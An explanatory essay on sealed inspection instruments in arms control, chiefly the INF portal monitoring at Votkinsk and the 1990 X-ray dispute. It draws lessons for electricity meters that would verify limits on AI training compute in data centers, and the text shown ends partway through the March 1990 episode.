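# Sealed inspection instruments inside a host state's facilities, and what they show about metering AI data centers

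## Why inspectors might want their own electricity meter in a data center

A sealed inspection instrument is a measuring device that a foreign government or international body installs in a facility it does not run and seals so that tampering leaves traces. Arms control has relied on such devices for decades. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, American inspectors kept their own equipment at the gate of a Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk. Engineers designed unmanned seismic stations to police a ban on nuclear tests. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, runs monitors in nuclear plants that work without an inspector present. Researchers who study possible treaties on artificial intelligence (AI) have recently proposed similar devices for data centers, the buildings that house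 the computers AI runs on, and an electricity meter is one of the simplest.

Inspectors might want to measure electricity because of how developers build large AI systems. During training, thousands of specialized chips spend weeks or months processing a huge amount of data and adjusting the system's internal numbers. Researchers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A common proposal would cap the FLOP used in one training run.

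Inspectors could check a limit on AI training partly through power use, because large training runs need a lot of electricity. The H100, an Nvidia chip often used as a yardstick in this field, is rated at 700 watts. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) also counts the rest of the server and the cooling, and arrives at about 26 kilowatts for 16 chips, or 1.6 kilowatts per chip, which is more than an average American household uses. On the same assumptions, a run of 10^27 FLOP completed within two years would need roughly 20,000 chips drawing an average of 32 megawatts, as much as 26,000 such households. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says that a data center with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city. Power on this scale is harder to hide than software,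 which can be carried out on a memory stick, because it has to come in through cables or from generators on the site, and inspectors can look for both.

Inspectors can only partly work out how much computation a data center has done from its electricity use, because the same amount of energy can produce different amounts of computation. The total number of operations is the integral over time of P(t) × e(t), where P is the power in watts and e is the number of operations the chips perform per joule. A meter measures P, but e depends on the chip, its temperature and the program it runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of a chip's capacity in use can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent.

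In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) quantify the largest hidden computation that a power record cannot rule out, as a fraction of the declared machines' capacity. Measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips gave 1.16 in the worst case, so the hidden work could exceed the declared machines' entire capacity. A cheating schedule that matched the expected energy hid at least 0.41 of that capacity. The figure fell to 0.059 only under the tightest restrictions, which included letting the inspectors re-run the declared work for comparison. A power reading is therefore one check among several, and it helps only if it is accurate.

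### Three sources of a power figure

Suppose two rival states agree to limit AI training, and one of them owns or can give orders to the electricity company that supplies a data center on its territory. The government under inspection would then also supply the figures for the site's electricity use, and it would benefit from understating them even slightly. If the records for Parshall's 32-megawatt site understated its consumption by 10 percent, the gap of 3.2 megawatts would be enough to run about 2,000 more chips.

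The most obvious source of data on a data center's power use is the utility's bill, which is based on a meter at the grid connection. These meters are usually accurate enough. The ones regional grids use to bill one another can be accurate to 0.1 percent, and Parshall gives 0.2 and 0.5 percent as other common grades. Utilities can also be good at detecting hidden power use. In British Columbia, BC Hydro compared readings from different points on its network and cut power theft, much of it by cannabis growers, by more than 80 percent. But BC Hydro wanted to find the growers because they were costing it money. A state utility has the opposite interest if its readings would expose its own government. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, notes that power monitoring needs the utility's cooperation, which limits its use between adversaries.

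The operator, meaning the company or agency that runs the data center, already has its own meters, which can give far more detail than a bill. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists power draw among the data that computing providers already record for commercial reasons. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) builds an audit on such records. The cloud provider compiles its allocation logs, billing records and, where available, power data, then calculates each customer's total computation by multiplying the chips' peak speed, their utilization, the seconds of use and the number of chips. This makes sense when the customer is the suspect and the provider keeps honest records, but not when the provider answers to the state under inspection, since the provider both keeps the logs and calculates the totals. Even where nobody alleges cheating, the Federation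 of American Scientists complains of inconsistent metrics and opaque reporting on AI's energy use.

The remaining source is a meter that the inspectors own. They would bring it, fit it to a cable, seal it and come back to read it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) suggests clamping a meter onto an input cable and securing it against the operator. According to the paper, the inspectors would then not need to trust the operator's chips or staff. The host would still control the building, the wiring and the guards, but to cheat it would have to defeat or bypass a physical device without leaving a sign, rather than just alter a number in a billing database. The inspectors could also compare their reading with the bill and the operator's log, since a match between those two proves little if one ministry stands behind both.

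### The inspectors' vocabulary

A household electricity meter works in much the same way, and most of the terms needed here also apply to it. The utility owns the meter, but it hangs in the customer's hallway, where the customer is alone with it for months. So the utility threads a numbered wire-and-plastic seal through the cover.

In an international agreement the customer's part falls to the host state, the state on whose territory the inspected facility stands. The utility's part falls to the inspectorate, the foreign state or international body that owns the instrument and draws conclusions from its data. Much of the writing on AI borrows the words "Prover" and "Verifier" from computer security for these two parties. The house, whose address both sides know, corresponds to a declared site, a facility that the host state has reported and opened to agreed inspection. (Finding sites that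 a state has not declared is a separate problem.)

The numbered tag is a seal, a uniquely identifiable closure that shows whether someone has opened a box, cable or valve. Any pair of pliers can cut it, but the customer can't put the same tag back, so tampering leaves evidence that an inspector can find. This makes the seal tamper-indicating. Baker and colleagues use "tamper-evident" for the same property and distinguish it from "tamper-proof" packaging, which is meant to prevent tampering and is much harder to build.

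Suppose the meter read 40,000 kilowatt-hours in January and reads 42,500 in July. The utility can charge for 2,500 kilowatt-hours without having watched the meter, because the wire is intact and the number on the tag matches the one the utility wrote down. Inspectors call this continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that lets them rely on earlier findings without measuring everything again. If someone had cut the wire in March, the utility would know that something had happened but not what, and it could no longer simply subtract the January reading from the July one.

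A household and its utility have different interests in what the meter reads, but where the state runs the grid, the utility is on the data center's side and the inspectors are outsiders to both.

### Meters in the proposals for verifying AI agreements

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by how much consent they need. It places energy monitoring under "national technical means", the arms-control term for methods a state can use without the other side's permission. A state could monitor energy use by obtaining grid data through espionage or by "using devices to measure grid activity". Either could reveal a large data center, or a known one that draws more power than its reported work would need. Wasil and colleagues call energy monitoring plausible in theory but "unproven in practice", and note that the other side could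 evade it by masking the load or placing the data center inside a power plant.

Economists have compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suspected from the mismatch that the growth figures were too high. This inference depends on the state having less reason to adjust the energy figures than the growth figures. A treaty that used electricity data as evidence of violations would give a state that runs its own grid a reason to adjust the energy figures too.

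The same paper lists physical access among the methods that need consent. Inspectors would visit data centers, match chip identifiers against declared inventories, read activity logs and look for tampering, and at some sites they might be present all the time. Wasil and colleagues name the IAEA's seals, each with its own identifier, as the most significant precedent for inspecting hardware in detail. But the inspectors' tasks do not include installing a meter, and the energy data come from outside the site.

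The case for giving inspectors their own electricity meter is implicit in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). They argue that access, such as physical inspection of data centers, can often substitute for verification technology that does not exist yet. Their examples are counting chips and installing security cameras. They are cautious about power measurements and expect that using them to tell what chips are doing would be difficult against a well-resourced state.

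Baker and colleagues come closest to proposing an inspector's meter. Their working paper, published through the research organization RAND, describes six largely independent "layers" of verification, one of which consists of analog sensors attached to the hardware from outside. The sensors are meant only to show that a declared data center does no large amount of undeclared work. One way to show this is to count the hours that chips are active, which the paper suggests doing with electricity meters on the power distribution unit that feeds each server. Tamper-evident packaging and video cameras would protect the meters.

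Following IAEA practice, inspectors would read the logs on site under the facility owner's supervision, and the owner could examine a random sample of the devices for unauthorized functions. The paper also warns that inspectors may have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators.

Inspectors also have to choose between metering the whole data center and metering each chip. A few standard meters may be enough for the whole data center, but their readings include the power used by cooling and other equipment, which inspectors then have to estimate and subtract. Metering each chip avoids the error in that estimate, but it may require redesigning the servers to fit thousands of small sensors between the chips and their power supplies.

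This arrangement is still a sketch. Baker and colleagues list designing and manufacturing suitable sensors, or identifying existing ones, among the open research problems. They also do not say who would own the meters. The inspectorate would trust the meters because they come from supply chains it trusts and both sides have vetted them, while the host would trust them because all parties use the same simple, open designs.

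*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) discusses electricity mainly at the level of the grid, where even coarse data could reveal data centers that a state has not declared. It adds that a detailed map of the grid is itself a strategic secret. Inside a facility, it treats power use as one of several extra channels, along with heat, sound and electromagnetic emissions, that could confirm what the host has declared. Both sides would cooperate fully in installing sensors to detect tampering. The study does not include a design for a meter.

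The UN Scientific Advisory Board's June 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, lists "tamper-detecting power meters" among devices that could be added to existing hardware. The meters would provide remote confirmation of their measurements and of their own uninterrupted integrity. The proposal takes up only part of one bullet point. Baker and colleagues would instead have inspectors read the logs on site, because remote transmission raises security concerns, which would matter to a host.

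Work from 2026 covers what a meter could detect in more depth than how to seal it. Using simulated data, Kimpson and colleagues calculate that a meter would have to take at least two readings a second to recognize an undisguised training run. They assume that the meter is outside the operator's control. Parshall studies monitoring of the grid and leaves monitoring inside declared facilities to others, but suggests that the two together could tightly limit what a declared site might hide.

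Wasil and colleagues propose using data gathered from outside the facility, and Harack and colleagues propose using mostly grid data, supplemented by jointly agreed sensors. Baker and colleagues and the UN board want meters inside the facility that the inspectorate can trust. None of these proposals specifies in detail an electricity meter that the inspectorate owns, including its enclosure, its seal, how it authenticates its data and what happens when it breaks.

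The value of such a meter depends on whether the inspectorate can trust its readings and whether a host state would accept it.

Inspectors need to trust more than the meter's electronics. They also need to know that the meter covers every relevant cable, that nobody has altered it between visits, and that the inspectorate receives the same numbers the meter recorded.

Engineers will find it harder to win the host state's acceptance than to make the meter informative. A foreign device wired into a strategic facility could be built for espionage or sabotage, and power data can reveal secrets. Harack and colleagues cite work showing that 1,000 readings a second from a single chip can leak data even from hardware designed to keep its computations confidential, a danger they do not see in aggregate figures. Finer readings taken closer to the chips would therefore tell the inspectorate more but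 give the host better grounds to refuse. Engineers can work on what a meter can show in a laboratory. The best evidence on whether a host will accept one comes from the missile plants, seismic stations and nuclear facilities where governments had to decide whether to let a rival's instruments in, and whether to let them stay.

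## Votkinsk: what American inspectors could install at a Soviet missile plant

In July 1988 the Soviet Union let American inspectors set up outside the gate of a plant that was assembling some of its most modern ballistic missiles. The plant was 15 kilometers from Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometers east of Moscow. Over the next year the Americans installed cameras, computers and infrared sensors at the gate. The INF Treaty and a set of equipment rules governed what they could install, down to the model of the printers.

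### Two missiles that looked alike

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, including the Soviet SS-20, a mobile three-warhead missile whose deployment had prompted the negotiations. The Votkinsk plant had assembled SS-20s and would keep assembling SS-25s, intercontinental missiles that the treaty did not cover.

Missiles of this kind consist of stages, each with its own rocket motor. In the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988), the Reagan administration told the Senate that the first stages of the SS-20 and the SS-25 were outwardly similar. The treaty allowed this similarity in only one stage, and only if the two missiles' versions of that stage were not interchangeable.

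Besides having similar first stages, the SS-20 and SS-25 traveled in canisters of similar size and weight, on similar railcars, according to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the official history of the American inspections. The main difference was inside the canisters. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and their second stages were 2.87 and 3.07 meters long, respectively. The US government worried that someone would ship an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister, so the inspectors were looking for a 20-centimeter difference inside a closed canister in a closed railcar.

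American inspectors could watch the plant's exits and patrol its fence 24 hours a day for up to 13 years, but they could not go inside. Inspectors relying on an electricity meter at a data center's grid connection would be in much the same position, since they would have to judge what goes on in a closed building from what crosses its boundary.

Eight times a year the Americans could also have a canister opened at the front to view the missile inside and measure its stages in place. These checks could miss a single hidden missile but would probably catch cheating on a militarily useful scale. Suppose the plant shipped 80 missiles a year (a figure chosen only for illustration) and the inspectors picked eight at random. If one SS-20 were hidden among them, the inspectors would have a one-in-ten chance of finding it. If twelve were hidden, they would have about a three-in-four chance of finding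 at least one.

The monitoring depended on what the plant made. Both countries would lose the right to monitor if, after the treaty's second year, the Soviets went 12 months without assembling a missile that resembled a banned one. They would regain that right when assembly resumed.

### The Soviet inspectors in Utah

The United States made no permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so it had no plant like Votkinsk for the Soviets to watch. For reciprocity, the treaty let the Soviets monitor a former production site instead. The Americans designated Hercules Plant No. 1 at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile from 1982 to 1987. Colonel Anatoly Samarin arrived there with 21 other inspectors on July 2, 1988, the same day the first American team reached Votkinsk. He delayed monitoring until July 5 out of respect for Independence Day.

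At Magna, 400 to 500 vehicles came and went each week through a main portal and two other exits. The Soviets installed television cameras and a sensor system called Kontrol'-1, which combined infrared beams with magnetic detectors. Any vehicle that could hold cargo at least 3.25 meters long and 1.02 meters across had to leave through the portal, where the inspectors could look inside. Trucks carrying nitroglycerin were an exception. The Soviets could measure each type once, and after that the trucks drove out without stopping, on 30 minutes' notice.

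Soviet monitoring of the former Pershing motor plant at Magna, Utah, meant that each government hosted a foreign inspection team and so had a reason to be careful about how it treated the other's. *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, another part of the same history, reports that the treatment of the Soviet team in Utah was a significant issue in the first meetings at Votkinsk. When American officials answered Soviet questions about Magna, they repeatedly cited the principles of adherence to the treaty and equal treatment at the two sites. The American commanders at Votkinsk often flew to Utah when they were home, to see the conditions that the Soviets would be comparing with those at Votkinsk.

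Two states that run large AI data centers could hold each other to the same standard. They would lose this restraint if only one of them admitted foreign meters.

### What the Americans had a right to install

Section IX of the treaty's Protocol on Inspection, included in the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987), covers the two plants. Each plant could have one portal for large shipments and no more than two other exits. Votkinsk's only exit was its portal, which had one rail line and one road. Aircraft could not land inside the fence except in an emergency. Before a shipment large and heavy enough to hold an SS-20 reached the portal, the Soviets had to declare whether it contained a missile of that size.

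The instruments would have been of little use without these rules, because even a perfect sensor at one gate can't detect a missile leaving by another. At a data center, an unmetered cable or a generator behind the meter would be equivalent to a second gate.

Section IX then let the inspecting side install several kinds of equipment, all of it outside the perimeter. It could put up scales, vehicle sensors, cameras and equipment for measuring vehicles. At the portal it could add an imaging machine, which at Votkinsk meant an X-ray machine, and devices for measuring missile stages inside their canisters. It could also install its own primary and back-up power sources, and it could use data authentication devices "as necessary".

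The host's main duty was not to interfere with the installed equipment or restrict the inspectors' access to it. It also had to help with the building work, at the inspectors' request and expense, by supplying concrete and lumber, digging trenches, laying foundations and connecting utilities. In return, the inspectors could not keep the host away from its own structures and security systems.

The *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which the two governments signed in Geneva on December 21, 1989, allowed either side to install devices for authenticating data "at a later date", once both had agreed on the devices' characteristics and use. The delay probably did little harm at Votkinsk, where Americans sat beside their equipment around the clock and collected its data through their own cables. Inspectors would need authentication from the first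 day in a data center, because nobody would be sitting beside the meter.

### Sensors, cameras and a generator

The American equipment began with a Pentagon request in 1986, before there was a treaty. Engineers at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, built a full-scale trial portal in Albuquerque in three months. *Sandia Technology* (1989) describes how the portal measured a passing truck with infrared beams like those that keep elevator doors from closing on people. One row of beams gave the truck's height, and another gave its position at each moment. A computer used both to draw the truck's profile and work out whether a banned missile would fit in the cargo space.

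At Votkinsk these infrared profilers stood on both sides of the road and the rail line, and vehicles passed them at no more than 10 kilometers an hour. Wire loops in the ground detected vehicles and their direction of travel. The inspectors controlled traffic lights and barrier gates. Cameras covered the portal, and their time-lapse recorders and monitors were in a building called the Data Collection Center. The two sides had to agree on what each camera could see.

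The treaty allowed less monitoring equipment than engineers could have supplied. For future agreements, Sandia National Laboratories proposed a zigzag fence around the whole plant, threaded with optical fiber that would set off an alarm if cut, and a satellite link to send pictures to a center abroad. At Votkinsk, the inspectors patrolled the fence on foot, and no satellite link sent data off-site.

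The Americans also had their own back-up power. The equipment list includes a generator rated at 250 kilovolt-amperes (kVA, a measure of electrical capacity), a tank for 1,890 liters of fuel, a switch to bring the generator online automatically, and a separate supply to keep the portal's electronics running during an interruption. The list also includes a 300 kVA main transformer but no main generator, which suggests everyday power came from the Soviet grid. The Soviets at Magna had more modest back-up power, with batteries that could run their equipment for up to 30 minutes.

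Back-up power matters wherever the host controls the supply, because the host could otherwise cut power to the inspectors' cameras for an hour and blame a grid failure. The problem would be worse in a state that runs both the grid and the data center, though a meter uses so little electricity that a battery could replace the generator.

### Why the inspectors opened railcars instead of weighing them

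Under Section IX, a vehicle needed further inspection only if it was both large enough and heavy enough to contain an SS-20. The inspectors could weigh every vehicle. Weighing would have let the Soviets keep a long railcar closed if its load was too light, so the Americans would not see what else the plant was shipping.

Nothing was weighed in practice, because the Memorandum suspended weighing at both plants. At Votkinsk the Soviets instead had to open every railcar at least 14 meters long, and every road vehicle with a cargo section at least that long, so that the inspectors could look inside. Shorter railcars and vehicles passed through unopened. Railcars that the Soviets declared to be carrying large missiles went through a separate procedure, which included measuring the canister.

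The 14-meter figure, the length of an SS-20 without its front section, came from a minute that the two sides signed in May 1988, weeks before the treaty took effect. The Soviets assured the United States that no shipment at least that large, but smaller than an SS-20 canister, would leave Votkinsk. This addressed the possibility that someone might remove the missile's nose, leave out the canister and slip the rest past a limit based on the canister's size.

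The Memorandum's terms suggest that the two sides dropped the scales because they had not agreed on how to weigh railcars, though it gives no reason. Either side could bring weighing back on six months' notice, provided that both had by then agreed on the scales and how to use them. The American list already named a model for road vehicles, but the scale and procedure for railcars, which carried the missiles, were still undecided. Opening the doors needed no such agreement. It also gave the inspectors more information, since an SS-20 and an SS-25 in their canisters weighed about the same and a scale could only have identified the light loads.

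The parties took a similar approach to breakdowns. If an infrared profiler failed, the inspectors measured vehicles by hand until it worked again. In both cases a person with a tape measure or a flashlight could do the instrument's job, so the inspections depended much less on the instruments. But nobody can examine a cable to find out how much electricity passed through it last month, so if a meter broke, inspectors could fill the gap only from other records.

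### How the host checked what came in

The Soviets had to let American electronics into a compound 50 yards from the main exit of a missile plant, and wanted to be sure the devices did only what the treaty required. The Memorandum gave both them and the Americans at Magna a long series of checks, which are easiest to follow through the example of one crate of television cameras bound for Votkinsk.

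The cameras had to be on the agreed list. An annex names each piece of equipment for each site, usually by manufacturer and model: Cohu cameras, Pulnix infrared sensors, Zenith and IBM computers, an IBM Pro Printer II. To replace a broken camera with another model, the Americans first needed the Soviets to agree that the substitute had a similar purpose and characteristics.

At least ten days before a shipment reached the Soviet Union, the American embassy in Moscow handed over an inventory. The inventory listed the weight and dimensions of each pallet, the contents of each container in terms matching the annex, and where at the portal each major item would go. Each container also had its own packing list.

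When the crate landed, the Soviets chose whether to examine it at the airport or at Votkinsk, and the American inspectors could be present. If the Soviets examined it at the airport, the Americans then repacked it and both sides put their seals on it. At Votkinsk the two sides checked the seals together, and the inspectors opened the crate in front of a Soviet escort.

The Americans also had reason to worry about the crate in transit. They could watch it at the airport and whenever workers moved it between vehicles. If there was an unforeseen delay, they could also watch it inside the vehicle. The double seals guarded against tampering by either side.

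The Americans could start installing the cameras only after the two sides had checked the contents against the list and signed a joint inventory. Before each piece of work, the Americans gave the Soviets the relevant drawings and manuals and explained them. They did the same with the manuals for operating and repairing the equipment. The Soviets could watch the installation, the testing and the daily operation.

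The last safeguard had no time limit. The Americans had to stop using a piece of equipment and take it out of the country if it was "established" that the equipment could perform functions unconnected with the inspection, even if it had never done so.

Read literally, this could have excluded almost anything with a processor in it. A personal computer has many uses unrelated to missiles, yet the Soviets accepted several. The negotiators must have relied on the list of models and some common sense to limit the clause. The clause also leaves open who establishes that an item has unrelated uses. The rule was clearer for items that inspectors carried in themselves. The American team leader could explain what the item was for. If the Soviet escort was still not convinced, the item stayed off the site while the two governments reviewed both men's written views.

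The patrol radios show how designers can satisfy such a rule. The radios could not contain any component that would let them work on more than one agreed frequency, and the host could examine them at any time to check. A host would more readily accept a data center meter if its makers left out everything it did not need, including any radio.

The host could check measurements as well as hardware. Before a weighing at an ordinary inspection, it could test the inspectors' portable scales with its own reference load. When the inspectors weighed a missile by hanging it from a load cell (a sensor that measures the pull on it), the host could connect its own load cell in series, so that both instruments bore the same weight at the same time. Two electricity meters on one cable would work the same way. Each side could trust its own meter, and any disagreement between the two would show up at once.

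### Choosing one detector in three

The most thoroughly examined instrument was a detector that measures fast neutrons coming through the wall of a missile canister. The two sides agreed on it for American inspections of Soviet missile bases and other facilities, where teams might find canisters that the Soviets said held SS-25s. The Americans did not use it at the Votkinsk gate.

Soviet staff would first take benchmark readings on two missiles of each type while the Americans watched. At a later inspection, a canister would pass if every reading came within 50 percent of the SS-25 benchmark. If any reading fell outside that range, the Soviets would have to open the canister. They would also have to open one canister that the inspectors chose at each site, whatever the readings.

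The Soviets had more reason to ask what else a detector of warhead radiation might record than they did with a tape measure. So the Americans had to bring three detectors, and the Soviets picked one and bought it. The Soviets had 30 days to study it and say whether they would allow detectors of that kind.

The other two stayed at the point of entry, in sealed containers inside a store that neither side could enter without the other. Between 30 and 90 days after delivery, the Soviets began examining these two, and had up to five days to do it. They could take them partly apart, but only in front of the Americans and by methods that did no damage. The Americans could then test the detectors to make sure they still worked.

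This procedure let the Soviets examine a detector that the Americans had not chosen for them. If the Americans had hidden a recorder in one of the three detectors, they would have had a one-in-three chance of selling it to the Soviets, and if they had hidden one in each, they would have been certain to. The inspectors benefited too, because the Soviets could take apart a detector that would never be used in inspections, while the limits on dismantling protected the ones that would.

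The random checks that Baker and colleagues propose for inspectors' devices in data centers would work similarly. Electricity meters are cheap enough that a host could take many more than one in three. But a host that spends a month with a copy also learns where the design is weakest, and could use that knowledge against the instruments in service.

A detector that passes one examination may not be sound a year later. When an American team arrived for an inspection, it had up to four hours to check the sealed containers and the detectors in them. If it found one container intact and the detector working, it used that detector. If someone had tampered with all the containers, the team used a new detector it had brought, after the Soviets had examined it. If a detector had failed inside an intact container, the Americans had to take it home and tell the Soviets what had gone wrong and how they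 would prevent a recurrence. An agreement on meters would need rules of this kind to distinguish a meter that has failed behind an intact seal, which is a maintenance problem, from one whose seal is broken, which may be evidence of cheating even if the meter still works.

### A year of installation

Colonel Douglas Englund led the first American team of 24 people to Votkinsk on July 2, 1988. None of the monitoring equipment was in place, so they started with tape measures. They lived in a hotel in the city, took a Soviet bus to the plant for each shift and worked from a temporary building on a 2.5-acre compound. A duty officer and three inspectors watched the portal day and night, and others walked the 4.7-kilometer perimeter in pairs. Soviet escorts and interpreters stood by when the inspectors measured a vehicle. At the end of each month, the results went into a report with two originals,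 one for each government.

The treaty allowed at most 30 inspectors at the site at a time. From August, most of them came from a contractor, the Hughes Technical Services Company. By mid-September it had 23 people at Votkinsk, including civil engineers, electronics technicians, linguists, physician assistants and cooks. A few American officers ran the site and dealt with the Soviets.

This is a large staff for one gate, and it may be the most important difference from what researchers propose for AI. The equipment at Votkinsk helped the resident inspectors but did not replace them. A host that accepted 30 resident foreigners could be more relaxed about their instruments, because it could ask them what each device was doing, and the inspectors would quickly notice if someone touched a camera. An agreement covering dozens of data centers could hardly put a team that size at each one, so its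 meters would have to work without the human presence that the Votkinsk arrangement depended on.

The treaty required each host to enable the other side to set up its permanent monitoring system within six months, but the work at Votkinsk took about a year. Soviet engineers prepared the ground, and the inspectors then spent thousands of hours on conduits, concrete foundations, cables and sensors through a winter when temperatures fell to -38°F. In January 1989, American transport planes made ten flights to Izhevsk, the nearest large city, with cargo for the compound. Soviet workers meanwhile built three dormitories, an office building, a warehouse and a sauna for the Americans.

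The Protocol gave the parties 30 days after the treaty took effect to agree on the inspectors' portable equipment, but they did not sign the complete equipment rules until more than 18 months after it took effect. Inspections went ahead in the meantime. The State Department notes that the two sides settled many of the questions in the first session of the Special Verification Commission, the joint body the treaty set up for such problems, and applied what they had agreed before they signed anything. The Americans therefore installed much of their equipment under provisional understandings. This can work when both governments want the inspections to succeed, but a government that wanted to delay could have refused to go ahead without a signed list.

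By June 1989 the inspectors were using the profilers, cameras and gates. They still lacked the X-ray machine, which was supposed to detect the 20-centimeter difference without opening a canister. The US government did not consider its monitoring fully operational without the machine.

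## The 1990 dispute over the X-ray machine at Votkinsk

The X-ray machine, which the Americans called CargoScan, was the last major piece of their equipment to begin operating at Votkinsk, and it caused the most serious dispute there. In March 1990, only ten weeks after the two governments had signed detailed rules for the machine, Soviet officials refused to let the inspectors use it, and three missiles left the plant unscanned.

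### What the inspectors could see

CargoScan worked much like an airport baggage scanner, but on the scale of a railcar. The inspectors attached the railcar to a cable and pulled it past a narrow vertical X-ray beam at about 15 centimeters a second, and detectors on the far side recorded the image strip by strip. Because the X-rays had to get through the railcar, the canister and a rocket motor full of solid fuel, the source was a linear accelerator that produced X-rays of up to 9 million electronvolts, more than a hundred times the energy of dental X-rays.

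According to the official history of the inspections, which the Federation of American Scientists keeps online, Soviet negotiators in Geneva had themselves proposed letting the inspectors use imaging devices. But a machine that could measure a rocket stage might also reveal how the Soviets had built the stage. The *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions* therefore limited the images to what the inspectors needed to tell the SS-25's second stage from the SS-20's, which was 20 centimeters shorter.

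The inspectors could image the 307 centimeters of the SS-25's second stage. They could also image 25 centimeters beyond the end where the scan began and 7 beyond the other, because nobody knew exactly where the missile sat inside the railcar. The image showed only two strips, one along the top and one along the bottom, and left out a band 139 centimeters high between them. The curved ends of the motor casing crossed the strips' inner edges at four points, which were enough to work out the stage's length.

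Each pixel covered 7.2 millimeters, so a difference of 20 centimeters spanned about 28 pixels and was easy to see, while details of a few millimeters would not show up. If the Soviets installed their own imaging machine at Magna, its resolution could be no better than 10 millimeters.

The Soviets could check that the Americans kept to these limits. They marked the outside of the railcar to show where the beam should go on and off, and they could shield the rest of the missile. Just before each scan, Soviet staff fixed small radiation detectors to the side of the railcar facing the source, some inside the permitted zone and some outside it. Both sides confirmed beforehand that the detectors read zero, tested two chosen at random against a known dose, and read them all after the scan. Between scans, the detectors stayed in a tamper-resistant container under joint control.

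If the image showed more than the permitted zone, the American inspectors had to erase it while the Soviets watched and scan again. They could not switch the machine on, even for a test, without telling the Soviets first, and the Soviets could measure the beam with their own instruments. When a scan succeeded, the image stayed in permanent storage at the portal. An inspector and a Soviet escort both signed two paper copies, which made it hard for either government to produce a different image later.

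The Soviets could find out for themselves what the Americans had imaged, because X-rays leave a dose on any detector in their path. A host would find it harder to check an electricity meter. It leaves no such trace on the cable, so the host could not tell from outside whether the meter was storing one reading an hour or a thousand a second. The host would have to examine the meter or see the data.

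### What happened if the machine broke

Before each scan, the inspectors calibrated the machine in front of the Soviets. If they found a fault, they had four hours to repair it, and after that the missile could leave without a scan. But if the fault was caused by the host or by *force majeure* (events outside anyone's control, such as a storm), the Memorandum required the railcar to wait until the machine worked again.

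The four-hour limit also applied after a scan. If an image was too poor to show whether the canister held an SS-20, the inspectors could check the machine against criteria that the two sides were to settle when they installed it. If the machine was working, they repeated the scan. If it was not and they could not repair it within four hours, the missile left. The monthly report had to explain every such case.

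Under this rule, the Americans, who owned the machine, bore the consequences of an ordinary breakdown. This gave them a reason to keep spare parts and technicians on hand, and it protected the plant's deliveries from delays caused by unreliable foreign equipment. The exceptions removed the Soviets' most obvious way to exploit the rule, since sabotaging the machine would have kept their own missile at the gate. But the Memorandum did not specify who would decide what had caused a fault, or what should happen if the machine worked but the two sides disagreed about whether it was ready for use.

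The rule also depended on being able to hold a railcar during a dispute. A data center would keep using electricity while the two sides argued about why its meter had stopped, unless the agreement required it to shut down.

### A machine more than a year late

CargoScan was supposed to be running by the end of December 1988, but the Americans were still testing it at home in the summer of 1989, according to Scott Ritter's *Sometimes Humanity Gets it Right*. Ritter, a Marine intelligence officer, was one of the first inspectors at Votkinsk. He traces the delay to how the negotiators adopted portal monitoring. The Americans first proposed it when the Soviets still wanted to keep some SS-20s, and the Soviets found the idea so intrusive that they agreed to give up all their SS-20s instead. In November 1987, weeks before the signing, the Soviets disclosed how similar the first stages of the SS-20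 and SS-25 were. The negotiators then brought portal monitoring back, with imaging technology that nobody had tested for the purpose, and left the details for later.

In June 1989, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the inspectors would "soon" have their X-ray scanner. According to the official history (Federation of American Scientists copy), Soviet officials still had to approve the technical documents that month, Soviet engineers had to finish the buildings, and the Americans had to ship and test the equipment. Soviet officials then had to approve the equipment and the operating procedures before scanning could begin.

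The Soviets did most of what the Americans needed. They laid the foundation, built a rail spur and put up a shielding wall. All the modules were in place by mid-November. The Americans installed the accelerator in January 1990, after both governments had signed the Memorandum. American experts then tested the machine and declared it ready.

They were under pressure to do so because Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents of the treaty in Washington had been citing the delay as evidence that nobody could verify it.

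### February and March 1990

In late February, Soviet officials raised objections about the storage of data on magnetic tape, the procedures for operating the machine jointly, and the safety of the X-rays. Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, the American site commander, answered each objection and said that the treaty and the Memorandum already authorized the machine and its procedures, but the Soviets disagreed.

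Justin Lifflander, another of the inspectors, writes in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2015) that the Soviets were wary of what the X-rays would do to the missile's solid fuel and what design details the images might reveal. Ritter adds that the Americans lacked the detailed drawings that might have convinced the Soviets the machine could not collect more data than the treaty allowed. Lifflander, Ritter and the official history are all American sources, so they give the Soviet reasons at second hand.

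The worry about the fuel looks like the weaker of the two objections. By the Memorandum's figures, each point on the railcar's near wall would have spent about a tenth of a second in the beam and received about a tenth of a rad, well below the dose from a typical CT scan. Manufacturers routinely X-ray solid rocket motors to look for cracks. The objection to magnetic tape is easier to understand. Analysts abroad could reprocess the data on a tape and learn more than a signed printout shows, and it would have been harder for the Soviets to confirm that the inspectors had erased a forbidden image from every copy.

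On March 1 the Soviets declared that a railcar carrying a missile was about to leave. The inspectors measured the canister by hand, and Peterson asked for a scan. The Soviets would not move the railcar to the machine. Both sides agreed to put the railcar in a heated inspection building inside the American compound while their governments discussed what to do. Lifflander says the White House had asked the Kremlin for a pause.

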